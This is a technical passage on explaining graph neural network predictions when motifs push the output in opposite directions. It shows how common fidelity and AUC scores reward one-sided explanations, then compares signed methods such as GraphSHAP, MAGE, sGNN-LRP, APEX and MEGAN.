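The two sets of explanations also describe different models, MEGAN itself and a separate GATv2 network. The models are equally accurate, but the edge-counting example shows that equally accurate networks can use different rules. MEGAN's training pushes one channel to account for above-average solubility and the other for below-average solubility. The GATv2 network was not trained this way, so its rules may separate less cleanly, and GNNExplainer's explanations may or may not describe them correctly.

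The four-graph test could help here, and for some molecules all four versions are real compounds. 4-Hexylresorcinol, for example, has a benzene ring with two OH groups and a six-carbon chain. Removing the chain gives resorcinol, removing the OH groups gives hexylbenzene, and removing both gives benzene (with hydrogen filling the open bonds). Running the GATv2 network on these four would show whether the chain and the OH groups push its prediction in opposite directions. If they do, an explanation of 4-hexylresorcinol that omits either one is incomplete.

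### Do signed explanations help anyone predict a model?

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's output. Apparently no study has compared the simulatability of signed and unsigned explanations of graphs with opposing motifs. Related studies have found mixed results.

The results with people are discouraging. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) showed each crowdworker 60 movie reviews, 40 of them with explanations of a model's predictions, and asked the worker to guess the model's output for the other 20. The model got half the reviews wrong, so workers couldn't succeed just by judging the sentiment themselves. Their accuracy was 68% with LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one input), 69% with attention weights and 75% with random explanations. The differences weren't statistically significant.

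*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) reports a study in which people judged how well a small subgraph reproduced the prediction for a larger graph. This measures whether an explanation seems adequate, but not whether it improves predictions. A reader could well rate a one-sided explanation highly, since the red motif alone leads to the predicted class.

Other studies replace people with neural networks. *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Teufel, Torresi and Friederich, 2023) trained GNN "students" with and without explanations, and found that relevant explanations let students learn from fewer examples. In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), students that received specially trained attention explanations imitated a text classifier better than students without explanations. It is unclear how far such results carry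 over to human readers, or even to other models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that attributions put into words produced gains when measured with a language model, but these gains didn't carry over to trained students. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict without relying on the explanations they receive.

The MEGAN experiment on RbMotifs comes closest to comparing signed and unsigned explanations. Teufel and colleagues trained one version on reference explanations that combined all motifs, and another on references that separated red from blue. Both had an average r² of 0.95, so the signs gave no measurable benefit. But these networks could also learn from the target values that red raises the target and blue lowers it, which someone looking at a single explanation cannot do.

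A direct experiment could show participants the full graph, its score and one type of explanation, then ask them to guess whether removing a given motif would raise, lower or not change the score. The network's outputs on the four versions of each graph would supply the correct answers. Participants who saw only the red motif should do worst on questions about the blue one, and those who saw both motifs without signs should tend to get the direction wrong.

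## Why do the usual quality scores approve a one-sided explanation?

Researchers usually score explanations and rarely test them on readers. A score compares an explanation with either the model's behaviour or a known right answer. In the running example, standard scores of both types can rate an explanation that omits the blue motif above one that includes it.

### Fidelity

Fidelity scores test an explanation by running the model on parts of the graph. Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full graph, $S$ the highlighted part and $G \setminus S$ the rest. For a hard mask, Longa and colleagues use two differences:

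$$F_{suf} = p(G) - p(S), \qquad F_{com} = p(G) - p(G \setminus S).$$

$F_{suf}$ is a loss, so lower is better. It measures sufficiency, or how well the highlighted part alone preserves the prediction. $F_{com}$ measures comprehensiveness, or how much the probability falls without the highlighted part, so higher is better. The combined score is the harmonic mean of $1 - F_{suf}$ and $F_{com}$, which Longa and colleagues call F1 fidelity:

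$$F_{f1} = \frac{2\,(1-F_{suf})\,F_{com}}{(1-F_{suf}) + F_{com}}.$$

For the graph with both motifs, the four possible explanations score as follows.

| Highlighted part | Sufficiency loss | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and blue | 0 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| red only | −0.22 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| blue only | 0.61 | −0.22 | −1.03 |
| neither | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

The incomplete explanation wins on every column. Red alone gives a probability of 0.95, so its sufficiency loss is 0.73 − 0.95 = −0.22. Removing red leaves only blue and a probability of 0.12, a fall of 0.61. Removing both motifs leaves a probability of 0.50, a fall of only 0.23, because the two effects partly cancel. (The F1 formula wasn't designed for negative inputs, so the −1.03 means little beyond "bad".)

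Longa and colleagues interpret a negative sufficiency loss as a sign that the explanation "manages to filter unnecessary parts of the graph". That makes sense for background that confuses the model, but the blue motif isn't unnecessary, since the model subtracted 2 because of it. The score also improves as the omitted motif becomes more influential. If blue subtracted only 0.5, red alone would have a sufficiency loss of −0.03. If blue subtracted 2.5, the loss would be −0.33.

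Some versions take the absolute value of each difference, including those that *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) lists as the common fidelity measures. This helps with sufficiency, where the complete explanation still scores 0 and red alone now scores 0.22, which is worse. It doesn't help with comprehensiveness, so red alone still has a higher combined score than the complete explanation, 0.69 against 0.38.

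Comprehensiveness also scores an explanation lower for including an opposing motif than for including irrelevant background. Adding background nodes to the red motif leaves the score at 0.61, because removing them changes nothing, while adding the blue motif lowers it to 0.23. The same 2025 study proves more generally that common measures of this type don't depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. In one test, a standard measure rose only from 18 to 21 out of 100 when the explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. An explainer tuned to these scores could therefore pad its output with background without lowering its score, but would lose points for showing counter-evidence.

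### Scoring a signed explanation

An explainer that computes both signs correctly can still receive the score of a one-sided explanation. Longa and colleagues average their scores over 99 thresholds after rescaling, and in the running example every threshold keeps red and discards blue. If the background has no effect on the model, the explanation gets the full 0.82, but only because the procedure removed its blue half.

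Taking absolute values first gives blue 0.67, so about two-thirds of the thresholds keep both motifs and the rest keep only red. As a result, the version that highlights both motifs gets a lower F1 score, 0.54.

A related problem affects scores computed by removing edges one at a time. Nerini and colleagues remove up to 100 edges, from highest attribution to lowest, and stop when the prediction changes or, in regression, when the output passes a threshold. Their "pertinence" score is the share of steps at which the output is lower than it would be under a random order. In the running example, the class changes once the red edges are gone, so the procedure stops before it reaches any blue edges at the bottom of the list. The score is therefore the same whether the explainer gave those edges −2 or 0.

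This may be why guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients inside the network, did so well in the benchmark. It matched gradient times input in edge pertinence on both regression tasks, scoring 1.00 for predictions about nodes and 0.97 for predictions about edges. Another possible reason is that these models had few opposing edges to discard. The benchmark used one synthetic dataset and a modified film-rating dataset for regression, and doesn't report how much of the evidence was negative.

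### Fidelity in regression

In regression, fidelity scores usually measure how far the output moves in either direction. On the running example, with a score of 1, this gives:

| Highlighted part | Change when only this part remains (lower is better) | Change when this part is removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| red and blue | 0 | 1 |
| red only | 2 | 3 |
| blue only | 3 | 2 |
| neither | 1 | 0 |

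The complete explanation now ranks first in the sufficiency column, but in the removal column it ranks below both one-sided explanations, including the one that shows only blue. If the two motifs cancelled exactly, removing both would change nothing, and the complete explanation would score 0 on removal, the same as an empty one.

Teufel and colleagues reported the relative fidelity of their explanations of RbMotifs, which is the removal score minus the score of random selections of the same size. The supervised single-channel MEGAN model matched the planted motifs best but had a relative fidelity of 0.53, compared with 0.78 for GNNExplainer.

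Cancellation would produce this pattern, but the comparison involves two different networks, which may react differently to missing nodes. Comparing GNNExplainer with plain gradients is fairer, since both explained the same type of GATv2 network. Gradients matched the planted motifs better on nodes and edges, yet had a lower relative fidelity (0.57). The standard deviations over 25 runs were 0.14 and 0.20, so I wouldn't read much into the exact gap. But the results show that the removal score and agreement with the planted motifs can rank two explainers in opposite orders.

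### Agreement with a known answer

The other common score compares an explanation with a reference, usually by AUC. Suppose the reference contains a red and a blue motif of equal size, and the explainer ranks the red motif above the background. The AUC then depends on where the explainer ranks the blue motif.

| Attributions for red, blue and background | AUC |
|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 (negative values set to 0) | 0.75 |
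| 3, −2, 0 (signed) | 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 0 (absolute values) | 1 |

The first row is the one-sided case already worked out for RbMotifs. In the second row, the signed explanation ranks blue nodes below the background, so they lose every comparison and the score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Yet this explanation is the most informative of the three. Setting its negative values to 0 removes information but raises the score to 0.75. Taking absolute values hides the signs and gives a perfect score.

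AUC also weights motifs by their number of nodes, regardless of their influence. If the reference consists of a nine-node grid and a five-node house, an explainer that highlights the grid but scores the house the same as the background gets an AUC of 0.82, while one that does the reverse gets 0.68.

The node AUCs of 0.73 for gradients and 0.70 for GNNExplainer on RbMotifs are close to 0.75, but this doesn't show that these explainers are one-sided. An explainer that found half of each motif would also score 0.75. And even if every RbMotifs graph had two different motifs chosen at random, only two-thirds of the pairs would be opposing, so an explainer that was one-sided but otherwise perfect would average about 0.83.

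A high AUC can also mislead, because an explanation can match the reference while the model relies on something else. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) trained self-explaining networks to output the explanations people expect, and found that these networks also used attributes their explanations left out.

### Benchmarks with nothing to omit

Many popular benchmarks can't reveal a one-sided explainer, because their graphs don't contain two opposing motifs at once. Each graph in BA-2Motifs, for example, has exactly one motif, so an explainer that always drops the opposing motif has nothing to drop and could score a perfect 1.

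*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) compares its chemistry benchmark with six others, including BA-2Motifs and the fluoride–carbonyl task, and lists only its own as having several admissible patterns per task. The benchmark has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting any of four halogens or any of a long list of structures that interfere with laboratory tests. But these patterns are alternatives that all favour the positive label, so they test how an explainer handles redundant patterns rather than opposing ones.

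For molecules without the pattern, B-XAIC treats an explanation as correct if no node or edge stands out. This is a sensible check for false alarms when the network has learned the intended rule. But if the network has learned that some other structure counts against the positive label, an explainer that correctly highlights that structure will fail.

Methods that compute signed values are evaluated on the same easy tests. *QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) proposes a quantum algorithm for exact Shapley values, which can be negative for opposing nodes. One of its datasets consists of pairs of small cycles, and the label depends on whether a bridge connects them, so there is only one pattern to find and no opposing pattern.

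The way researchers combine results can also hide omissions. When Longa and colleagues rank explainers, they keep only the highest-scoring class for each combination of dataset, network and explainer. In House-Color, an explainer that finds the green house in positive graphs but never the blue house in negative graphs is therefore not ranked lower for missing the blue house.

### The case for leaving out the opposing pattern

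One can reasonably argue that an explanation should omit counter-evidence if its purpose is to show what guarantees the prediction, rather than what influenced it. An explanation is sufficient in this stronger sense if every input that contains it gets the same predicted class.

Suppose a model classifies a node by whether it has more red than blue neighbours, and every node has exactly five. One node has three red neighbours, one blue and one grey. The three red neighbours guarantee the result, because even if the other two were blue, red would still win three to two. No two of them would be enough. A person who wants to know why the model chose red can reasonably accept "these three neighbours are red" as the whole answer. The blue neighbour counted against red but couldn't have changed the outcome.

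A one-sided explanation is the right one for some purposes. For example, an auditor who has to check a decision needs a guarantee that it follows from a few verified facts, and adding the blue neighbour would only make the list of facts longer.

But a guarantee doesn't describe how the model reached its output. Another model might predict red whenever a node has at least three red neighbours and ignore blue ones. The same three neighbours would guarantee its prediction too. The two models disagree about a node with two red neighbours, one blue and two grey, but the sufficient explanation of the original node doesn't show this. It also guarantees only the predicted class, and the original model's confidence could rise considerably if a grey neighbour replaced the blue one.

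The defence is weaker still in regression. Suppose the model outputs the number of red neighbours minus the number of blue ones, which is 2 for this node. The three red neighbours guarantee only that the output is at least 1. Guaranteeing the exact value takes all five neighbours, including the blue one, and anyone who asks why the prediction is 2 rather than 3 needs to see the blue one. The defence applies again if a chemist needs to know only whether solubility exceeds some limit, because that is a classification problem.

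### When no guarantee exists

The guarantee in the voting example depends on the fixed number of neighbours. With no limit, four blue neighbours could join the three red ones and reverse the result. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a theorem about explainers that select part of an input, such as a subgraph. They define a "co-bound" as an input contained in another input with a different label, and prove that an explainer that gives a sufficient explanation for every input exists if and only if there are no co-bounds.

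To prove this, suppose $x$ is contained in $x'$ and the two have different labels. Any explanation of $x$ is part of $x$, so it is also part of $x'$ and can't guarantee the label of $x$. If there are no co-bounds, each input can serve as its own explanation, because every input that contains it has the same label.

In the majority example, the task is to decide whether a string of letters has more As than Bs. The string AA does, but AABBB, which contains it, doesn't. Even the whole string AA can't guarantee the answer, because the answer also depends on the absence of further Bs.

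The running example behaves the same way if the model counts copies. A graph with one red motif scores 3. Adding two blue motifs changes the score to 3 − 4 = −1 and flips the class, so the red motif doesn't guarantee the class if graphs can contain two blue ones. In general, if adding opposing motifs to a graph can flip its class, that graph is a co-bound. Tasks without opposing motifs can be much easier. For "contains a benzene ring", the ring is a sufficient explanation because adding atoms elsewhere doesn't remove it.

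Weinbauer and colleagues found co-bounds in nine of ten real datasets of molecules, proteins and text. In MUTAG, a small dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 25 of 183 molecules (14%) are contained in a molecule with the other label. In the larger Mutagenicity dataset, only 13 of 4,333 are. These counts come from the datasets' labels, so they apply to any classifier that reproduces those labels, but a trained network that makes errors may have more or fewer co-bounds. The counts also don't show that chemical opposition caused each case.

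The theorem also shows a gap between the defence, which concerns every input that contains the explanation, and the sufficiency score, which checks only the explanation by itself. Weinbauer and colleagues call the requirement that a prediction stay the same after deletions "deletion sufficiency", and show that it can be met trivially. If a model predicts that a graph has no cycles, no part of that graph has cycles either, so any single node passes. A good sufficiency score therefore doesn't establish that a one-sided explanation guarantees anything.

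The difference between reproducing an output and guaranteeing it is clearest when two motifs cancel exactly. An empty graph then reproduces the output of 0 but doesn't guarantee it, since the full graph could contain only one of the motifs and have a nonzero output. An explanation guarantees the output only if it shows both motifs, assuming a graph contains at most one of each.

### Measures that disagree

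The 2025 study by Azzolin and colleagues shows that faithfulness measures, which test whether an explanation reflects what the model uses, aren't interchangeable. They differ in how they compare the model's outputs before and after the graph is changed, and in which changes they allow. Some delete everything outside the explanation, some delete random edges, and some replace the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph. The study proves that, for some models and graphs, a different choice of allowed changes can by itself move a score across its entire range.

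The effect also appeared in practice, though less strongly. The team scored the explanations of three GNNs with built-in explanations on a synthetic dataset. LECI had the highest sufficiency (81, against 78 for GSAT) when the test replaced the surroundings and deleted random edges, but GSAT had the highest (84, against 82 for LECI) when the test only deleted edges. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the rankings.

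The one-sided explanation fails the study's strict definition of sufficiency, which requires that no change outside the explanation affect the output at all. Deleting the blue motif changes the probability from 0.73 to 0.95. But this definition is too strict to use in practice. The study proves that for GNNs that preserve every distinction between graphs, an explanation of a graph-level prediction that is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary must be the entire graph. Practical measures therefore have to allow some omissions, and the usual ones are especially lenient when the omitted part is an opposing motif.

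### Testing the scores on known failures

In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues tested faithfulness measures on explanations they knew to be wrong. In one task, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to its class. The team trained self-explaining networks to highlight the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The part of the network that selects the explanation counts the red and blue nodes, then indicates the class by highlighting the green or violet node. The networks reached at least 99% accuracy, although their explanations included neither the red nor the blue nodes.

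A good measure should reject these explanations. The table gives the percentage that each measure rejected for three types of network, using up to 50 altered graphs per explanation.

| What the measure changes | SMGNN | GSAT | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything outside the explanation | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Replaces everything outside the explanation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Deletes random edges outside the explanation | 0 | 11 | 8 |
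| Deletes the explanation | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| Alters both parts using the importance scores | 5 | 50 | 39 |
| EST | 48 | 49 | 48 |

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is the team's own measure. It considers every graph $G'$ that contains the explanation $R$ and is itself part of the original graph $G$, and takes the largest change in output:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big),$$

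where $f$ is the model and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. There are usually too many such graphs to try, so in practice EST samples them. With more samples, its rejection rate on this task rose to about 65%.

EST can detect cancellations that ordinary sufficiency misses. Suppose a graph has a green motif worth +1, a red one worth +3 and a blue one worth −3, for a score of 1. Highlighting only green reproduces the score because red and blue cancel. EST also scores green and blue together, which gives −2 and flips the class.

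Whether EST detects the omission in the running example depends on $d$. EST has only two cases to check between the red motif and the full graph, red alone and red with blue. Both give the positive class, so a version that counts class changes, like the one behind the table, accepts the one-sided explanation. A version that compares scores gives the one-sided explanation a difference of 2 and the complete explanation a difference of 0. The choice of $d$ therefore matters as much as the choice of test graphs for opposing motifs.

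The experiments cover only self-explaining networks, so they don't test EST on post-hoc explainers. EST may also reject a good explanation because one of the sampled graphs looks unlike anything in the training data, a risk the team accepts to catch more bad explanations. It also can't detect padding, since highlighting the whole graph always gives a perfect score of 0.

EST doesn't check signs either. Teufel and colleagues designed a score that does, Fidelity\*, for MEGAN's separate positive and negative channels. They suppress one channel at a time and measure how far the output moves, counting a move in the expected direction as positive and a move in the wrong direction as negative. The score is the average over the channels.

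If suppressing a channel removes exactly the contributions of its motifs, the running example gives these values:

| Positive channel | Negative channel | Fidelity\* |
|---|---|---|
| red | blue | (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 |
| red | empty | (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 |
| red and blue | empty | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| blue | red | (−2 − 3)/2 = −2.5 |

The complete, correctly signed explanation ranks first because the score removes red and blue separately, so their effects can't cancel. The same calculation would work for a post-hoc explainer with signed attributions. The researcher would first decide what counts as removing a node, then remove the nodes with positive values and those with negative values in separate runs.

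## Which methods show both patterns, and what do they cost?

The method that needs the least computation is to run GNNExplainer twice, once for each class. Each run keeps the motifs that favour the class the user chooses, so the run on the opposite class should keep the opposing motif.

### Asking about the opposite class

In the running example, $z = 3R - 2B$, the first run explains the positive class, and its best mask keeps red ($r = 1$) and drops blue ($b = 0$). In the second run the loss is

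$$L_{\text{rev}} = -\log \sigma(2b - 3r),$$

which is lowest at $r = 0$, $b = 1$. The size penalty pushes the background to 0 both times. Subtracting the second mask from the first therefore separates all three parts of the graph:

| Mask | Red | Blue | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive class | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative class | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −1 | 0 |

He et al. applied this subtraction to Negative Evidence, and the result closely matched the raw edge gradients, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

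The subtraction recovers the direction of each influence but not its size, since +3 and −2 become +1 and −1. Cosine similarity barely reflects this loss, because (1, −1) and (3, −2) have a similarity of 0.98. The subtraction probably lost little on Negative Evidence anyway, because a network that compares two counts should weight red and blue about equally.

The second run is useful even when it returns an empty mask. In a graph with only the red motif, an empty mask gives the lowest reversed loss, which suggests that nothing opposes the prediction. With a single run, the user can't tell whether the opposing motif is absent or GNNExplainer left it out.

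Two GNNExplainer runs take 200 optimisation steps under PyTorch Geometric's defaults, while raw gradients take one backward pass, so gradients are the better choice for a one-layer linear network. A deeper network might justify the extra computation, because GNNExplainer also tests lower edge weights, whereas raw gradients are computed only at full weight. But the theory behind subtracting one run's result from the other's assumes that an edge's gradient keeps its sign at every weight, and this held for almost no edge in the graph classification experiments by He and colleagues. Their result for the subtraction comes from the one-layer linear network, where the assumption holds.

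He and colleagues propose the reversal for binary classification. With more than two classes, the predicted class has no single opposite. One could look for the mask that makes the predicted class least likely, which in the three-colour version of Negative Evidence would keep both blue and green neighbours. Finding out which class each neighbour is evidence for would take one run per class.

SubgraphX also finds blue instead of red if it searches for the subgraph with the highest Shapley value on $-z$ rather than $z$. Finding both requires a second search.

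### Regression needs two masks

A regression model has no opposite class. Changing the target from 1 to −1 doesn't help, because infinitely many soft masks satisfy $3r - 2b = -1$, including one with only blue ($r = 0$, $b = 1/2$) and one with both motifs ($r = 1/3$, $b = 1$).

A more promising formulation would learn one mask that raises the output and another that lowers it, each with a size penalty of $\lambda$ per motif:

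$$\max_{r,b}\; (3r - 2b) - \lambda(r + b), \qquad \min_{r,b}\; (3r - 2b) + \lambda(r + b).$$

The first mask keeps only red if $\lambda < 3$, and the second keeps only blue if $\lambda < 2$. The penalty $\lambda$ acts as a threshold in the units of the prediction, so a chemist could set it to the smallest change in solubility they want to see.

This proposal is apparently untested. The main risk is that a regression output has no upper limit, so an optimiser maximising it may find a partly erased graph that produces a high output for reasons unrelated to the real molecule. Deleting each highlighted motif from the original graph and rerunning the network would catch this.

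One can get a similar result with existing software by turning the question into a classification problem. This means treating $\sigma(z - c)$ as the probability that the molecule is more soluble than a reference value $c$, such as the average solubility. GNNExplainer can then explain "above" and "below" in separate runs. DGL always applies a softmax, which produces the same probability if the two classes have the scores $z - c$ and 0. However, the sigmoid flattens for predictions far from $c$, so the mask may hardly move from its starting values.

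### A signed value for each motif

Shapley values give both the direction and the size of a motif's influence. Each value is the average change in the score when that motif is added, taken over the possible orders of adding the motifs one at a time to an empty graph.

| Order of joining | Red's effect | Blue's effect |
|---|---|---|
| red, then blue | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| blue, then red | 1 − (−2) = 3 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
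| average | +3 | −2 |

The values add up to the score of 1. The order makes no difference here because the motifs don't interact. In the model $R(3 - 2B)$, where blue only weakens red, red adds 3 without blue and 1 with it, while blue adds −2 with red and 0 without it. The Shapley values are the averages, +2 and −1. They still have opposite signs and add up to 1, but they don't show that blue has no effect without red.

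GraphSHAP, by Perotti and colleagues, computes such values for a list of motifs that the user supplies. The motifs can come from an expert or from a search for frequent patterns in the data. GraphSHAP masks every subset of them, runs the classifier on each resulting graph, and combines the outputs into a score between −1 and 1 for each motif. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier the user can query.

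GraphSHAP can mask a motif in two ways. "Remove" deletes the motif's edges. "Toggle" deletes those that exist and adds those that don't, so it can also score a motif that is missing from the graph. In the synthetic experiment with six motifs, toggling gave scores that followed the expected ones more closely than removing did, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

With two motifs, "remove" needs the four graphs of the four-graph test. With $m$ motifs it needs $2^m$ graphs, which is 1,024 for ten motifs and infeasible for 100. The approximation uses two comparisons per motif. One deletes the motif from the full graph, and the other restores it to a graph with all the listed motifs masked. Ten motifs then need 22 graphs. On the brain scans, the approximate scores had a median correlation of 0.997 with the exact ones.

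This shortcut also works on the saturated example $z = 3R - 2\min(1, B_1 + B_2)$, where saliency and occlusion both gave the blue copies 0. Deleting one copy from the full graph changes nothing, but restoring it to the masked graph lowers the score by 2. The average for each copy is −1, its exact Shapley value.

(The weights printed in the paper differ from the standard Shapley weights. In the running example they would give 1.33 and −0.89, which have the right signs but add up to 0.44 instead of 1. Anyone who needs the scores to account for the whole prediction should use the standard weights.)

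GraphSHAP assumes that each node represents the same entity in every graph, as in brain scans. For molecules, the user would first have to locate each polar group and carbon chain, but the masking would then work the same way. Masking chemically meaningful pieces is an established idea in this field, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) base their explanations on it in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*. The bigger limitation is that GraphSHAP scores only the motifs on the list, so the carbon chain's influence doesn't appear if nobody lists it.

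### Values for single nodes

One way to avoid the list is to compute Shapley values for single nodes and then add them up. Suppose the network in the running example recognises a motif only when all five of its nodes are present. The Shapley values then divide each motif's contribution equally among its nodes, so each red node gets 0.6 and each blue node −0.4. Adding up the values within each motif gives +3 and −2 again.

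The difficulty is that the model may have to run on every subset of a molecule's atoms, and a molecule with 30 atoms has $2^{30}$ subsets, about a billion. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) needed only 7,693 model calls for one such molecule. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, isn't a version of GraphSHAP despite its name.

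GraphSHAP-IQ reduces computation by using the limited reach of message passing, in which each node's final vector depends only on a neighbourhood of nearby nodes. If the network then sums or averages these vectors and applies a linear output layer, the score is a sum of terms that each depend on one neighbourhood. GraphSHAP-IQ can therefore compute exact values for the whole graph by testing only the subsets of nodes that fit inside a neighbourhood.

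In a network of this type, two motifs that are too far apart to share a neighbourhood cannot interact. If one raises the score and the other lowers it, they are purely opposing, and there is no need to check for an interaction separately.

For motifs that are close together, GraphSHAP-IQ can report interactions between nodes as well as values for single nodes. The most detailed interactions assign each group of nodes the part of the output that none of its smaller subgroups accounts for. If we treat each motif as one unit, the model $R(3 - 2B)$ is described exactly by 3 for red, 0 for blue and −2 for the pair.

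The requirements rule out max pooling and networks with several layers after pooling. Muschalik and colleagues found that with several such layers, interactions can extend beyond the neighbourhoods, so the result is no longer exact. They also simulate removing a node by replacing its features with the graph's average. In RbMotifs, that average would be a blend of colours, which the network might not treat as neutral.

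### MAGE searches for motifs of both signs

MAGE finds the motifs itself. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* introduced the method in 2024 and criticised existing explainers for looking only for structures that support the prediction.

MAGE first measures how strongly each pair of nodes works together. For nodes $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of other nodes, it computes

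$$\delta_{ij}(T) = f(T \cup \{i,j\}) - f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T \cup \{j\}) + f(T),$$

where $f$ is the model's output, and averages this over many sets. If a set of nodes falls into disconnected pieces, MAGE runs the GNN on each piece and adds the outputs. This keeps it from judging the model on broken graphs unlike anything in the training data. The resulting average is the Myerson-Taylor interaction index, which combines two earlier extensions of the Shapley value.

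MAGE then looks for several separate, connected motifs, with limits on their number and their total size. Let $A(S)$ be the sum of the pair values inside a motif $S$. The search maximises

$$|A(S_1)| + |A(S_2)| + \dots + |A(S_m)|.$$

In the running example with five-node motifs, each of the ten pairs in the red motif has a value of 0.3 and each pair in the blue motif has −0.2, so $A$ is 3 for red and −2 for blue. MAGE takes the absolute value for each motif separately, so an explanation with both motifs scores 3 + 2 = 5, while one with only red scores 3. SubgraphX has to put both motifs into one subgraph, where their values cancel to 1. MAGE can show both motifs only if the user allows at least two motifs and enough nodes for both.

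MAGE multiplies positive pair values by a setting called $\tau$ and negative ones by $1 - \tau$, so it ignores opposing motifs at $\tau = 1$ and weights positive and negative values equally at $\tau = 0.5$.

In the main text, the only evidence that MAGE finds negative motifs is one graph, the earlier example of a grid with a five-node cycle inserted by hand. The GNN classified this graph as a grid. With $\tau = 1$, MAGE highlighted only the grid. With $\tau = 0.5$, it highlighted the grid as positive and the cycle as negative. An easy check would be to delete the cycle and see whether the grid score rises.

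All the benchmark scores use $\tau = 1$, because the reference explanations contain only positive motifs. On the house and grid dataset, MAGE reached an F1 score of 0.83 for overlap with the planted motif, compared with 0.59 for the next best method. On Mutagenic, where a molecule can contain several relevant groups, MAGE separated the groups perfectly, while SubgraphX scored 0.60 out of 1. The team gave each explainer the number of nodes and motifs to look for, which a real user wouldn't know. MAGE did well at finding supporting motifs, but these scores don't measure how reliably it finds opposing ones.

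MAGE also needs fewer queries to the GNN than its closest competitors. On a dataset of sentences, it needed about 2,000, compared with 17,000 for the game-based method with the next-lowest count and 255,000 for SubgraphX. MAGE needs fewer than SubgraphX largely because it computes the pair values once and reuses them throughout the search.

### Reading a motif's value from inside the network

A user with access to the network's internals can score a whole motif in one backward pass. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, build on a version of LRP that divides the output among walks. A walk is a signal's route through the network, with one node per layer. A subgraph's score is the sum of the shares of all walks that stay inside it.

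The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. A five-node subgraph in a seven-layer network can have $5^8 = 390{,}625$ walks. Xiong and colleagues' method, sGNN-LRP, avoids listing them by adding up the values of all the subgraph's nodes at each layer before continuing to the next. For a seven-layer network on BA-2Motifs, this reduced the time per subgraph from 142 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. sGNN-LRP works on trained GIN and GCN models.

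Its values can be negative, so a user could score the red and blue motifs in two passes. Whether the blue one comes out negative depends partly on a setting, however. A common LRP rule replaces each weight $W$ with $W + \gamma \max(0, W)$, which strengthens positive weights, and then divides the output in proportion to the new contributions. Applying this to the last layer of the running example gives:

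| $\gamma$ | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1.06 | −0.06 |

The total is always 1, but the explanation becomes more one-sided as $\gamma$ grows. If the two motifs cancel exactly, any positive $\gamma$ gives both 0, because there is no output to divide. Someone looking for opposing motifs should therefore keep $\gamma$ at or near 0.

Walks that cross from one motif to the other belong to neither, so the values of adjacent motifs may not add up to the prediction. Xiong and colleagues offer a variant that also counts walks that partly leave the subgraph, but gives them less weight. Their experiments measure speed and how well the values rank nodes. Their only dataset with planted motifs has one motif per graph, so the method remains untested on opposing motifs.

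APEX, from *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, changes the network so that integrated gradients can be computed exactly. Ordinary integrated gradients approximates an integral by sampling points along a path. APEX's network, PolyGIN, replaces each ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned. This makes the output a polynomial in the node features, and each block at most doubles its degree. A standard integration rule is exact for a polynomial of known degree if it uses enough points, and eight are enough for a network with four blocks.

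The result is a signed value for every node, and the values add up exactly to the difference from the baseline output. PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary GIN on four of five datasets and slightly higher on the fifth. Training sometimes took longer, for example 800 epochs instead of 100 on Mutagenicity.

For opposing motifs, though, APEX improves only slightly on ordinary integrated gradients. That method already produces signed values, and a user can reduce its numerical error by sampling more points. APEX's guarantee doesn't extend to existing networks with ReLUs or attention. Its fidelity tests also rank nodes from the highest signed value down, so they mostly measure how well it finds supporting nodes.

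### MEGAN gives each direction its own channel

MEGAN, the network with which Teufel and colleagues first noticed one-sided explanations, avoids the problem by producing two masks as part of its computation. For regression, one mask should contain what lowers the prediction and the other what raises it.

Every layer has one attention head per channel. An attention head learns how much weight each edge should get, and MEGAN adds up a head's raw edge weights over all layers and converts the sum to an importance between 0 and 1. Each node gets an importance too, based on its final vector and the importance of its edges. Write $V_{v,k}$ for the importance of node $v$ in channel $k$ and $h_v$ for its final vector. MEGAN pools the nodes once per channel,

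$$h^{(k)} = \sum_v V_{v,k}\, h_v,$$

joins the pooled vectors, and computes the prediction from the result. The masks therefore control what reaches the last step.

Nothing in this design makes one channel negative and the other positive. That is the job of co-training, an additional loss that asks the importances alone to give a rough prediction. For a graph with a target above the reference value, the importances in the positive channel should add up to the distance from the reference. For a graph below it, the same applies to the negative channel. (The printed formula lacks an absolute value. Taken literally, it would ask a sum of non-negative importances to match a negative number.)

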